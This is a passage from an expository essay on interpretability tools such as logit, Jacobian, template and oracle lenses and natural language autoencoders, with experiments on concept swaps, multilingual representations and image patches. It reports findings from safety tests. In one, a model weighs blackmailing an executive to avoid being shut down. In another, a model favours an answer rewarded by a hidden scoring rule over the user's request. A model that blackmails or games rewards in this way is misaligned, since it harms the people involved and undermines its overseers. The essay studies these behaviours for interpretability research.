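*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) found that saying a word and reasoning with it also involve different directions in the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. The prompts gave five examples of countries with their capitals, then a new country such as France. Adding Tokyo's direction to the state at the last token can change the answer from *Paris* to *Tokyo*. This worked for at least 90% of prompts from layer 7 onwards with logit lens directions, but only from layer 28 with J-lens directions. Exchanging France for Japan at the country's token can also change the answer, but leaves the model to work out the capital. At layer 20,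 this worked for 73% of pairs with J-lens directions and 2% with logit lens directions. The two lenses' directions for the same word were almost perpendicular at layer 8, with a cosine of 0.06, and became similar only near the last layer.

A disposition to say a word can also go unexpressed until the context prompts it. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the *lightning* direction to the states of the user's message. The model did not say "lightning" until it reported what it had detected. This doesn't happen in every architecture. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) ran similar experiments on Huginn, a model that applies the same four layers repeatedly. When they changed something the model had worked out itself, it said the new word 98% of the time, but it reported none of the 97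 concepts they injected.

### Swapping spider for ant

A researcher can test the content reading by changing the state and checking an answer other than the word itself. If the *spider* direction only made the model more likely to say "spider", swapping it for *ant* should only make the model more likely to say "ant". If later layers treat the state as representing an animal, the model's answer for the number of legs should change. When Gurnee and colleagues made this swap, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

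A swap first measures how much of each direction the state contains, then exchanges the two amounts. With the two J-lens directions as the columns of a matrix $V$,

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the two amounts $c$ that best account for the state, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. Suppose *spider* and *ant* lie along the first two of three axes and the state is (5, 1, 3). The swap turns it into (1, 5, 3), and whatever the third entry represents stays the same. The team did this at every token position.

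In another example, the model was given the line "The soldier marched into the night," and planned to end the next line with *fight*. The lens showed this word before the line began. The line ended in "the coming fight", but when the team swapped *fight* for *light*, it ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which a simple push towards saying "light" would not explain.

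The team then ran 50 two-hop prompts, in which the model has to identify something unnamed and then recall a fact about it. They chose each replacement at random from the same category and counted a swap as successful only if the model's top prediction became the answer that fitted the replacement. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The readings may have been right even where the swap failed. Nanda points out that averaging produces noisy directions, and that the noise probably does more harm in an intervention than in a reading, because the intervention adds it to the state.

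A stricter test uses the same swap for several questions. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, and swapped France for China for each one. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. A general tendency to say "China" would not produce three different correct answers.

This was a favourable case. The full test had four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions per category and twelve pairs of concepts per question. Of the 192 swaps, 76 succeeded, and 101 succeeded when the team doubled the strength of the swaps. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had shown only weakly before the swap. Countries swapped most reliably and number words poorly. The model may compute with small numbers in some other form, or the J-lens directions for number words may be inaccurate.

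Swaps show how later layers use a direction. To support the content reading, we also need evidence that the direction tracks its subject across different texts. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by building a probe for each concept without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the states from prompts that implied the country through different clues, and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then approximated each probe with a combination of 25 J-lens directions, which typically captured only 10% to 15% of its variance. Swapping only that part changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 60% when they swapped the J-lens directions for the concepts' names. So the states from the China prompts share a component that J-lens directions can express, and the model uses it much as it uses the direction labelled *China*.

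### Does the direction already contain the answer?

The swaps could succeed even if no later layer looks up how many legs an ant has. Suppose the *spider* direction contains a little of the direction for *8*, and the *ant* direction contains a little of the direction for *6*. If each share is 0.3, moving 10 units from *spider* to *ant* also removes 3 units of *8* and adds 3 units of *6*, which might be enough to change the answer.

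Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediates, *spider* and *ant*, or the answers, *8* and *6*, at different depths. If the intermediate swap worked only because it included part of the answer's direction, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier at the median. This is good evidence against the confound, since a small share of the answer's direction should not work in layers where the whole direction does not.

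Nanda considers a subtler version, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might get *Paris* by combining a general direction for Frenchness with one for capital cities, without first identifying the country and then looking up its capital. Combining Frenchness with a direction for countries would give *France*. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the intermediate (such as France) in the middle layers worked much better than swapping the answer (such as Paris). If the model were relying on Frenchness, the two swaps would work about equally well. But in his team's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better. He suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were linearly related.

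Researchers therefore have to check the layer-timing result for each model. Even if Nanda's alternative is right for Qwen, the content reading is only slightly wrong, because a state that carries Frenchness still represents something French, if not specifically the country. But the claim that the model reasons in two steps would fail.

Zahedi and colleagues ran two-hop questions on Gemma, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the token "Dallas", the J-lens typically ranked the state among its top five words from layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. Replacing the state at that token in layer 21, for example Texas with California, made the model give the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. Replacing the city, for example Dallas with Oakland, succeeded in only 65%, which suggests that later layers use the state and not just the city's name.

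For cities in other countries, swapping countries in the same way succeeded in 98% of pairs. But at the last token, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of those questions, as it would if the model had memorised which capital goes with which city. For American cities, the state appeared before the capital in 92% of questions. The swaps therefore worked at least as well where the order of the readings did not suggest two steps, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the model normally takes both.

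The appropriate reading of a word can change within one prompt. The J-lens also shows *Texas* at the last token of the Dallas question, but swapping it for *California* there makes the model answer "California" rather than "Sacramento", so at that position the word behaves like a candidate for output.

### Words with several senses

Even when the content reading is right, the word may be ambiguous, like *bug*, which can mean an insect or a software fault. A word fragment on its own can be even more ambiguous. Barez and colleagues point out that if the lens shows only *photo*, the reader can't tell whether it stands for photoperiodism or something else.

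Ambiguity can also stop the Jacobian lens from detecting a word at all. Zahedi and colleagues tried swaps on prompts that asked for an antonym or a French translation, and at most 7% succeeded. Copying the whole state from a prompt with the new word succeeded in 80% to 88%, so the states did contain what the model needed. But at layer 4 the lens ranked these words only about 200th at their own tokens, whereas it ranked a country's name first or second. Words with more senses in WordNet, a lexical database, ranked worse. (It lists 24 for *flat* and one for *decorative*.)

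They attribute this to averaging over contexts, which keeps only a word's consistent effects. A country's name has much the same effect everywhere, while *flat* has different effects in texts about music, housing and tyres. The context doesn't determine which sense applies until around layer 16. By layer 21 or 22, the model has already transferred the word's information to the later tokens that use it, which leaves few or no layers where a swap could work. The swap worked for only one of 100 antonym pairs. Replacing *undue* with *rural* changed the answer to *urban*, but only at layers 18 to 20.

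He and colleagues designed Sparse Readout Prism to recover the sense from the score. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few directions out of a large set, on the rows of $W_U$. The row for token $v$ becomes

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i + r_v$$

Here $\mu$ is the average row, each $d_i$ is the direction of a shared feature, $z_{v,i}$ is the amount of that feature in the row, and $r_v$ is whatever the features fail to capture. In Qwen3.5-2B there are 65,536 features, and each row uses at most 256. If $\tilde{h}$ is the state that a lens passes to $W_U$, the difference between the scores of tokens $A$ and $B$ is

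$$\tilde{h}\cdot(w_A - w_B) = \sum_i (z_{A,i} - z_{B,i})(\tilde{h}\cdot d_i) + \tilde{h}\cdot(r_A - r_B)$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. Suppose the row for *bug* is the sum of a software-fault feature and an insect feature. A state from a text about programming might match those features by 6 and 1, and a state from a text about gardening by 1 and 6. Both give *bug* a score of 7, but the contributions distinguish the two states. For the programmer who "filed a" *bug*, the features account for 20.43 points of the lead over *insect*, and the remainder accounts for −0.06. The largest contributions come from features related to software defects.

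He and colleagues checked whether this works for other ambiguous words, using texts labelled with the intended sense. For each sense, they chose the eight features that best distinguished it in one set of texts, then used those features to classify the senses in another set. Accuracy, averaged so that common senses did not dominate, was 89.9% on Qwen3.5-2B and 92.3% on the 9-billion-parameter version, compared with about 41% when they shuffled the training labels. A simple classifier using the whole state reached 95.8% and 97.1%, so the sense was available in the state even though the single word did not show it.

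The method still requires interpretation. Researchers label each feature by listing the tokens that use it most, so they still read the state through words, only more of them. The features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. A newly trained autoencoder recovered 72% to 75% of the tokens that two earlier ones agreed on. The reconstructed rows are not always accurate enough to replace the originals. In Gemma-4-E2B, they preserved the model's top token for only 33% of states.

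### Do models think in English?

Lenses often show English words while a model is working in another language. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues started much of the debate about what this means with *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). They applied the logit lens to Llama-2, whose training text was almost 90% English. When the model had to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, the lens showed *flower* in the middle layers, and the Chinese character 花 scored higher only near the final layer. This happened in models of three sizes. They avoided the tuned lens because training it to match the final Chinese word would have removed the English stage they were looking for.

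In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, much of a middle state points in directions that have almost no effect on the next-token scores. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no particular language, rather than translating into English and back. They think these concepts lie closer to English words because the model saw so much English. On this view, *flower* is correct as content, and it appears in English because the English row is nearest.

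In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defend the stronger claim that models make key decisions in a space shaped by English. They had four models write sentences in other languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, the share of words for which it did ranged from 41% in Aya-23, the model with the most multilingual training, to 71% in Gemma-2. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but words such as "the" and "of" seldom did in Aya-23 and Llama-3.1.

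They also steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector to the states. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language. They argue that the source language should make little difference if the models' concepts are independent of language. But English sentences might give the cleanest estimate of a shared concept in a model that performs best in English, so the result doesn't show that the concept itself is English.

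Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether language and concept can vary separately. They took the last token's state from a prompt asking Llama 2 to translate "book" from German into Italian, and inserted it into a prompt translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. When they inserted the state before layer 12, the model still gave the Chinese for "lemon". Between layers 12 and 16 it gave the Italian for "lemon", and after that the Italian for "book". The output language had therefore entered the state before the concept did. When they averaged the states for one concept across several languages, the model translated the concept better than usual. If each concept were tied to a language, the average should have been an unusable mixture. This is strong evidence that languages share concepts, though the shared concepts could still lie closest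 to English words.

The language of the readings also depends on the training data. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared models on translation from English into Chinese. Readings from the middle layers were mostly English for Llama 3.1 and mostly Chinese for a Llama-2 model with extensive further training on Chinese. For Aya-23, English was the strongest of several languages, which included Japanese even though the task did not involve it. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found mostly Japanese words from the early layers of CAT-Thinking on an English question, and many Chinese words in Qwen-3. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found that 38.5% of the top words for an audio model were Chinese, even though the recordings and prompts were in English.

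Some of the English may not be part of the concept. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tracked English function words, which carry little content, in prompts going from English to Norwegian Nynorsk. The logit lens gave these words a total probability of 0.012 at layer 16, 0.47 at layer 22, and 0.03 by layer 33. Patching experiments showed a similar pattern. The paper concludes that the middle layers default to English and other well-represented languages in Latin script before they shift to the target language.

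Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). The middle layers showed the English words *big* and *bigger* along with the Chinese answer. When the team swapped those English directions for *long* and *longer*, the answer became 长, the Chinese for "long". So the model uses what the lens labels *big* when it produces a Chinese answer. This is one example, and it does not establish that the representation is English. If the model has one direction for bigness that lies partly along both *big* and 大, a swap along either could change the model's representation of bigness.

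Nanda is also wary of the readings themselves. A token's score is

$$w \cdot h = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta$$

so it depends on the length of the token's row as well as its angle $\theta$ to the state. Suppose the rows for *flower* and 花 make the same angle with a state, but the English row is 20% longer. If 花 scores 5, *flower* scores 6, and softmax makes it about 2.7 times as probable. Nanda suggests that English rows may be longer because English tokens are more common. In Llama-2-70B, Wendler and colleagues measured an average row length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23, which leaves room for such a bias. Scaling all the rows to the same length before ranking them would test it. The objection doesn't apply to the swap, whose effect on the answer does not depend on which word ranks first. Nanda's team replicated the multilingual results on Qwen, for both reading and swapping, and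 on balance he thinks that models represent things in English by default, though he suspects that Chinese models use a mixture.

He and colleagues found a more basic problem with inferring a model's language from its readings. They built one Jacobian lens from English texts and another from Chinese texts, then applied both to the same states. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens gave *London* and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦, the Chinese word for London. On Qwen3.5-9B, the lenses' top words differed for 51% to 80% of prompts, depending on the layer. On Ministral-3-8B, they differed for 64% to 100%, compared with 1% to 10% for two lenses built from different texts in the same language.

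This follows from the disposition reading. The lens scores a word by a state's average effect on the model's output, so the score depends on which texts the researcher chose. In Chinese texts, for example, a state about London makes Chinese words more likely. Sparse Readout Prism found that when the top words differed, the same feature still contributed most to both scores in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral.

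He and colleagues conclude that the language of the words does not establish the language the model computes in. This is convincing for the Jacobian lens. The ordinary logit lens is not built from such texts, so their experiment does not directly undermine the earlier studies of Llama-2. But $W_U$ is learned from a particular mixture of languages, and the logit lens's words could depend on that mixture in a similar way. A more direct test would be to build a lens from Chinese texts, swap 大 for 长 along its directions, and see whether the model's answers to *English* questions change too.

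## Concepts that have no single word

Whichever texts a researcher builds a lens from, it can return only entries from the vocabulary. The coverage assumption, that these are enough, can fail in four ways:

- A concept has a name, but the name takes several tokens, like *blackmail*.
- A concept is finer than any word, like one particular shade of green.
- The content is a relation between concepts, such as who is eating whom.
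- The content is a quantity or a shape, such as how full a line of text is.

### Names that take several tokens

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the top entries in a Jacobian lens readout from this transcript are *black* and *ext*, presumably the starts of "blackmail" and "extortion". For a question that involves photosynthesis as an unstated intermediate step, the closest entry the lens gives is *phot*.

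The J-lens doesn't extend easily to whole words. Each of its directions belongs to one token, and the score of a word's second token depends on the first one already being in the text. The team therefore built a *template lens*, which takes a different route. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each, ending just before the word would naturally appear and never using it. They ran the model on these passages and averaged its states at the last position. If $\mu_w$ is the average for word $w$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, the word's template at a given layer is

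$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which states vary a lot anyway. Suppose states have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and the average for *blackmail* differs from the overall mean by (10, 2). Leaving out $\lambda$, the template is (0.1, 2). It points almost entirely along the second axis, where a difference of 2 is more unusual than a difference of 10 along the first.

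The template lens reads *blackmail* and *photosynthesis* as whole words. On 126 questions with intermediates of one to four tokens, it did about equally well at every length. The J-lens did well on single tokens but much worse as the names got longer, and averaging its scores over a name's tokens didn't help. The template lens also worked for swaps. The model answers "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and swapping the template for *Tchaikovsky* with the one for *Beethoven* changes the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens directions for *tch* and *beeth* does not.

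These swaps matter because the templates come from states in which the model is about to say the word, so a high score could reflect only the model's upcoming word. In the composer question, the model is about to say a nationality, not a name. In early layers, though, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does. At the final layer, the model's next word is among the top ten only 67% of the time. A few words also ranked highly on many transcripts for no apparent reason, and the team removed them from the list. Each template takes a few hundred runs of the model, so the full list takes millions. Someone also has to choose the words in advance.

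No one can list every phrase in advance, so the team also built an *oracle lens*, which uses two more trained models. One learns from templates to turn any phrase $p$ into a vector $r(p)$, and then stays fixed. The other, the oracle, sees a hidden state and proposes phrases. Reinforcement learning rewards it when a weighted sum of their vectors comes close to the state:

$$h \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k\, r(p_k), \qquad c_k \ge 0$$

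On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance after whitening, which rescales the states so that every direction varies equally. The other 69% may include content that no phrase expresses, but it also includes anything the templates estimate badly, so it doesn't measure how often the coverage assumption fails.

The phrases can be much more informative than single tokens. When a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the oracle lens gives *this dosage be toxic and*. In the email test it gives *blackmail him by revealing*, and for a faulty piece of code, *delete keys while iterating*. But at most positions the phrases only predict the coming text. At full stops, line breaks and similar places they are more often comments on the situation, although the model's own continuations from those places contain no such comments. The reader has to judge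 which kind each phrase is. The method also takes by far the most compute of the three, since it requires fine-tuning two models. The team expects it to produce fewer fabrications than natural language autoencoders do, because the model that turns phrases into vectors can't adapt to the oracle's fabrications.

### Finer than any word

People can distinguish shades of green that they have no words for. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans doubted that we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. If he was right, a person's experience can represent a shade they have no concept of. Philosophers call this nonconceptual content.

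John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that the person does have a concept, which they can express as "that shade" while looking at a sample. He held that this counts as a concept only if the person can still recognise the shade after the experience ends, at least briefly. Sean Kelly objected in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001) that we can often tell two shades apart side by side but can't pick out either one afterwards. Christopher Peacocke, who had defended nonconceptual content in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), objected that "that shade" requires the general concept of a shade, and that someone without it could still see the same colour.

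A vocabulary readout would not distinguish one green from another, whichever side is right, because even if McDowell's concepts exist, the words "that shade" are the same for every shade. The debate still helps clarify what would count as nonconceptual content in a model. For example, suppose every lens reads two image patches as *green*. The model represents their shades more finely than its words do if its states differ consistently between the shades, and if exchanging that difference changes an answer that depends on it, such as which patch is bluer.

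To meet McDowell's requirement, the model would also have to recognise the shade later. This is easier for a transformer than for a person, because attention can retrieve information from an earlier position's state, whereas human memory of a shade fades. A model might therefore pass this test without having anything we would want to call a concept. Kelly's objection is also weaker for a system that can look back at the sample.

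Some evidence suggests that models could represent unnamed shades. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a finding by Modell and colleagues that models' representations of colours lie along a curve in order of hue. A curve through *green* and *blue* also has points between them, only some of which have names. The finding doesn't establish whether a model ever uses the unnamed points.

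Text also contains many categories that no one has needed a word for. When the J-lens team used a sparse autoencoder to break Claude's states down into features, one feature responded to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another to the variable in a loop that counts down. The top J-lens tokens for these features were unrelated to what the features appeared to represent. English can describe both in a phrase, so they are easier to put into language than a shade of green, but a list of single words still misses them.

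### How concepts fit together

If a readout contains *spider*, *legs* and *eight*, the state might represent the fact that a spider has eight legs, a group of eight spiders, or a question about legs that someone has wrongly answered with eight. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the J-lens treats a state as an unstructured collection of concepts and can't show how they combine.

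Two states can represent different situations and still produce the same list of words. Suppose the first entry of a state is how strongly it represents *spider*, the second is how strongly it represents *fly*, and the third is 1 if the spider is eating the fly and −1 if the fly is eating the spider. The states for the two situations are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). The lens directions are (1, 0, 0) for *spider* and (0, 1, 0) for *fly*, so both words score 1 in both cases and the lists are identical. Later layers can use the third entry, but neither word's score depends on it. Even if the direction for a token such as *former* lay along the third axis, a reader who saw *former* in the list would not know what it referred to.

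The third entry is necessary because adding vectors loses their order, so *spider* plus *fly* equals *fly* plus *spider*. If a task depends on which is which, the model must store that separately, either in extra directions or at different token positions. The J-lens paper cites a similar finding by Bogdan and Lindsey, that models store a person's name or traits in one format while the text is discussing that person and in another format afterwards. Researchers need more than a list to recover such structure. In the experiment that Chalmers describes, for example, an extra probe matched names with countries.

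A list also doesn't show whether several words stand for several things or for one. When Claude had read only the word "shark", the J-lens showed *whale*, *fish*, *swimming*, *submarine* and *ocean*. After Claude had read the first few words of an 80-word list from a single category, nearly all 80 appeared, including those it had not yet read. The team interprets these words as jointly representing the category. When the words on the list had nothing in common, only about six of those already read appeared at any point, and one or two at any single layer. Someone who counted the words in a single-category readout would greatly overestimate how many separate things the model was tracking.

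This limit affected an automated auditor that used the J-lens to investigate transcripts. In one of them, the model saw a scoring rule that rewarded even numbers. The user then asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 42. The auditor had to decide, among other things, whether the model registered that its answer achieved a hidden goal. The J-lens gave *reward*, *contestant* and *rejection*, which fit that claim but also fit several others, and the auditor called its evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive". Its score for this transcript was 4.5 out of 10, compared with 10 when it used natural language autoencoders. (The comparison favours the autoencoders, because their readings had also supplied the correct answers.)

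The oracle lens does better here because a phrase such as *expose his affair and* contains some grammar. But it returns separate phrases, so the relations between them are still missing.

### Quantities and shapes

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line, even though its input is tokens, not characters. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's layer-2 states for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these 150 averages. In those dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles.

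A standard probe would not reveal this shape. A linear probe predicted the character count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which might suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line. But suppose the state for count $n$ is

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{n}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{n}{10},\ \tfrac{n}{100}\right)$$

A probe that uses only the third entry gets every count right. But from 42 to 43, the third entry changes by only 0.01, while the first two move the point by about 0.1. Most of the difference between neighbouring counts is in the entries the probe doesn't use.

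The curve is a compromise between giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction, which would use too many dimensions, and placing them all on a single line, where neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart unless the line were extremely long. Normalisation would undo much of the benefit of a longer line by removing differences in length. A curve also makes comparison easier. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each point lines up with the point for a slightly larger line width. The dot product between the two is then large when the line is almost full. Changing the state's position on the curve changes where the model breaks the line.

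The vocabulary contains names for these counts, but tokens are discrete, while the model's count is approximate and continuous. The researchers found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and probes trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about five characters. When a different Claude model silently counted a line of 40 characters, the J-lens showed *forty* along with *39*, *41*, *43*, *fifty* and *thirty*. It is hard to tell from that list whether the model has one rough estimate or is considering several exact ones. Longer descriptions don't necessarily help. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar features in open models and reports that automatically generated labels often miss their role in counting.

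Something similar may explain why swaps failed for number words. When the J-lens team tested whether one swap works across several questions, 42 of 48 swaps between countries produced the intended answer, but none of the 48 swaps between number words did. In most of the failed swaps across all categories, the model still gave the right answer for the original concept. The team suggests that the model computes with small numbers in a form it can't put into words, or that the J-lens directions for number words are inaccurate.

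The second explanation fits the arithmetic results. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens showed *21*, then *42*, then *49* in successive layers of Claude Opus 4.5, so it can detect at least some numbers the model has computed. But it might capture only a small part of how the model represents them. Suppose the state for three is (1, 0, 4), where the first two entries are the amounts of *three* and *seven* and the third is a position on a curve. Swapping *three* for *seven* gives (0, 1, 4). If later layers mostly use the third entry, they still compute with three.

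But the same arithmetic would apply if the third entry belonged to a separate system for calculation, as in the first explanation. To test which explanation is right, researchers could use the method from the character counts, which subtracts the average state for one number and adds the average for another. They could then ask the model both to name the number and to calculate with it. If the same part of the state controls both answers, the model can put that part into words and the J-lens directions are inaccurate. If different parts control them, the model calculates with a representation that it doesn't use to name the number.

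### Image patches as a test

Vision-language models are a harder test of coverage because part of their input was never in words. An image encoder divides a picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A connector maps these vectors into the language model, which processes them alongside the text. No one has assigned words to the patches, and there may be no single word that fits a patch showing the corner of a roof or a stretch of wall.

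Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared three ways of reading patches in 15 such models. The logit lens compares a patch's state with the output table, embedding lookup compares it with the input table, and their own method, LatentLens, compares it with the language model's states for words in sentences. They ran about three million image captions through each language model, stored the states from eight layers, and searched for those closest in direction to the patch's state. For a patch showing a church tower, one match was the word "clocks" in a caption about a large tower. Since each match comes with its sentence, the method can join word fragments, such as *b*, *elf* and *ry* into "belfry".

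GPT-5 judged whether the top five words fitted each patch, and it agreed substantially with human raters. Averaged over models and layers, it found 68% of patches interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with embedding lookup and 24% with the logit lens. GPT-5 saw only single words, without the captions around them, so longer descriptions can't explain the difference. Most of the patches that the logit lens failed to read did have a fitting word, but the logit lens missed it by using the wrong coordinates. Even at the input, the patches most resembled text states from the middle layers, which is a reason to expect both embedding lookup and the logit lens to do badly.

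The 68% is weaker evidence that words capture the information in the patches. A patch counted as interpretable if at least one of five words named something in it, something related to it, or something elsewhere in the picture. A word like *tower* can meet that standard while leaving out the tower's colour, outline and exact position. LatentLens also always returns its nearest matches, however poor they are. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues report that in three models a few stored states were the nearest match for most patches, whatever the image showed. Rescaling each dimension fixed this. They have not tested whether the words they find affect the models' output.

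The methods also differ on patches that contain writing. For a patch showing the word "couch", LatentLens returned *couch*, whereas the logit lens returned likely continuations such as *potato*. The logit lens treated the patch as text to continue, so it gave reasonable predictions of the next word that didn't describe the patch itself.

Its scores can still contain information that the top words don't show. If *yellow* ranks 900th for a patch, *red* 4,000th and *blue* 6,000th, no colour appears among the top words, but the order suggests yellow. *Encoded but Unused* uses such comparisons across all layers, with a small classifier trained on labelled images, to detect an object's colour, material or shape. Combined with a probe for the object, the method separated correct from incorrect attributes in two models with scores of 0.95 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper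 estimates that the models had encoded the necessary evidence in 84% and 70% of the cases they got wrong. But the researcher has to choose which colours to compare, so the method can't find a shade that isn't on the list.

Researchers can also train a model so that its image patches decode to suitable words. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, found that the logit lens often locates objects poorly in newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. They added a training objective that raises the score of *cat* for patches that show a cat and lowers it for the others, and the lens then located objects much more sharply. For "a woman in a blue shirt", the objective raises the scores of *woman*, *blue* and *shirt* separately over the same region, but nothing in it links the blue to the shirt.

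## Translating states into sentences instead of single words

A sentence can say that the shirt is blue, so a method that turned hidden states into sentences would answer many objections to the coverage assumption. Anthropic published such a method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in May 2026. But the NLA makes the meaning assumption harder to defend, because its training does not directly reward true sentences over false ones.

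### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the input is a hidden state and the code is English text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two copies of the model under study.

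The first copy, the describer, gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. In that prompt, the hidden state takes the place of one token's input vector. The describer then writes four or five short snippets of text. The second copy, the rebuilder, sees only this text. It has just the layers up to the one the state came from, and a learned affine map turns its state at the last token into an estimate of the original. If $D$ is the describer, $R$ the rebuilder and $z$ a description sampled for the state $h$, training minimises

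$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(h)}\ \|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{h}$ is the average state:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

If states lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean, and the rebuilt states miss by 3, the FVE is 0.7.

The rebuilder learns by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement because it affects the loss only through the words it samples. It writes several descriptions of the same state, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty keeps the describer's style close to its original style.

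An untrained copy produces nonsense when given a middle-layer state in place of a word, because it has never processed such an input. The team therefore first gave Claude Opus 4.5 many truncated texts and asked which features a language model would use to predict what came next, focusing on what it must be "thinking about" where the text stopped. They trained the describer to produce Claude's summary from the state at the last token, and the rebuilder to produce that state from the summary. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the state. This stage gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

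Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't require a description to be readable, or even to "bear any semantic relation" to what the state contains. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up. Unlike the oracle lens's phrase vectors, the rebuilder can also adapt to whatever the describer writes.

### Editing descriptions and changing the output

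The evidence that the descriptions are informative anyway comes mainly from interventions. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it usually ended the second line with *rabbit*. The NLA's description of the state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team replaced every word related to the rabbit rhyme with a mouse equivalent (so "carrots" became "cheese"), rebuilt a state from each version, and took the difference $\Delta$. They then added it to the model's own state at the line break:

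$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the state outright with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it did work on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

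Adding a *mouse* direction might only make the model more likely to say "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem by using the prompt in which a scoring rule rewards even numbers and the user asks for an odd one. The team edited the descriptions to state that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting difference at a single token of the rule. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector of the same kind. The edit didn't name any number, so it probably changed something the model uses to choose one.

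Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state affects the choice but dispute that it is a belief about rewards. It could also be a record of the instructions or a disposition towards one kind of answer, and the edit would have the same effect in either case. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine the more modest conclusion that the words "rewarded" and "penalised" bear roughly their usual relation to the model's behaviour in this case.

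The descriptions also led researchers to a fact they could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

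### Detecting suspicion of a test

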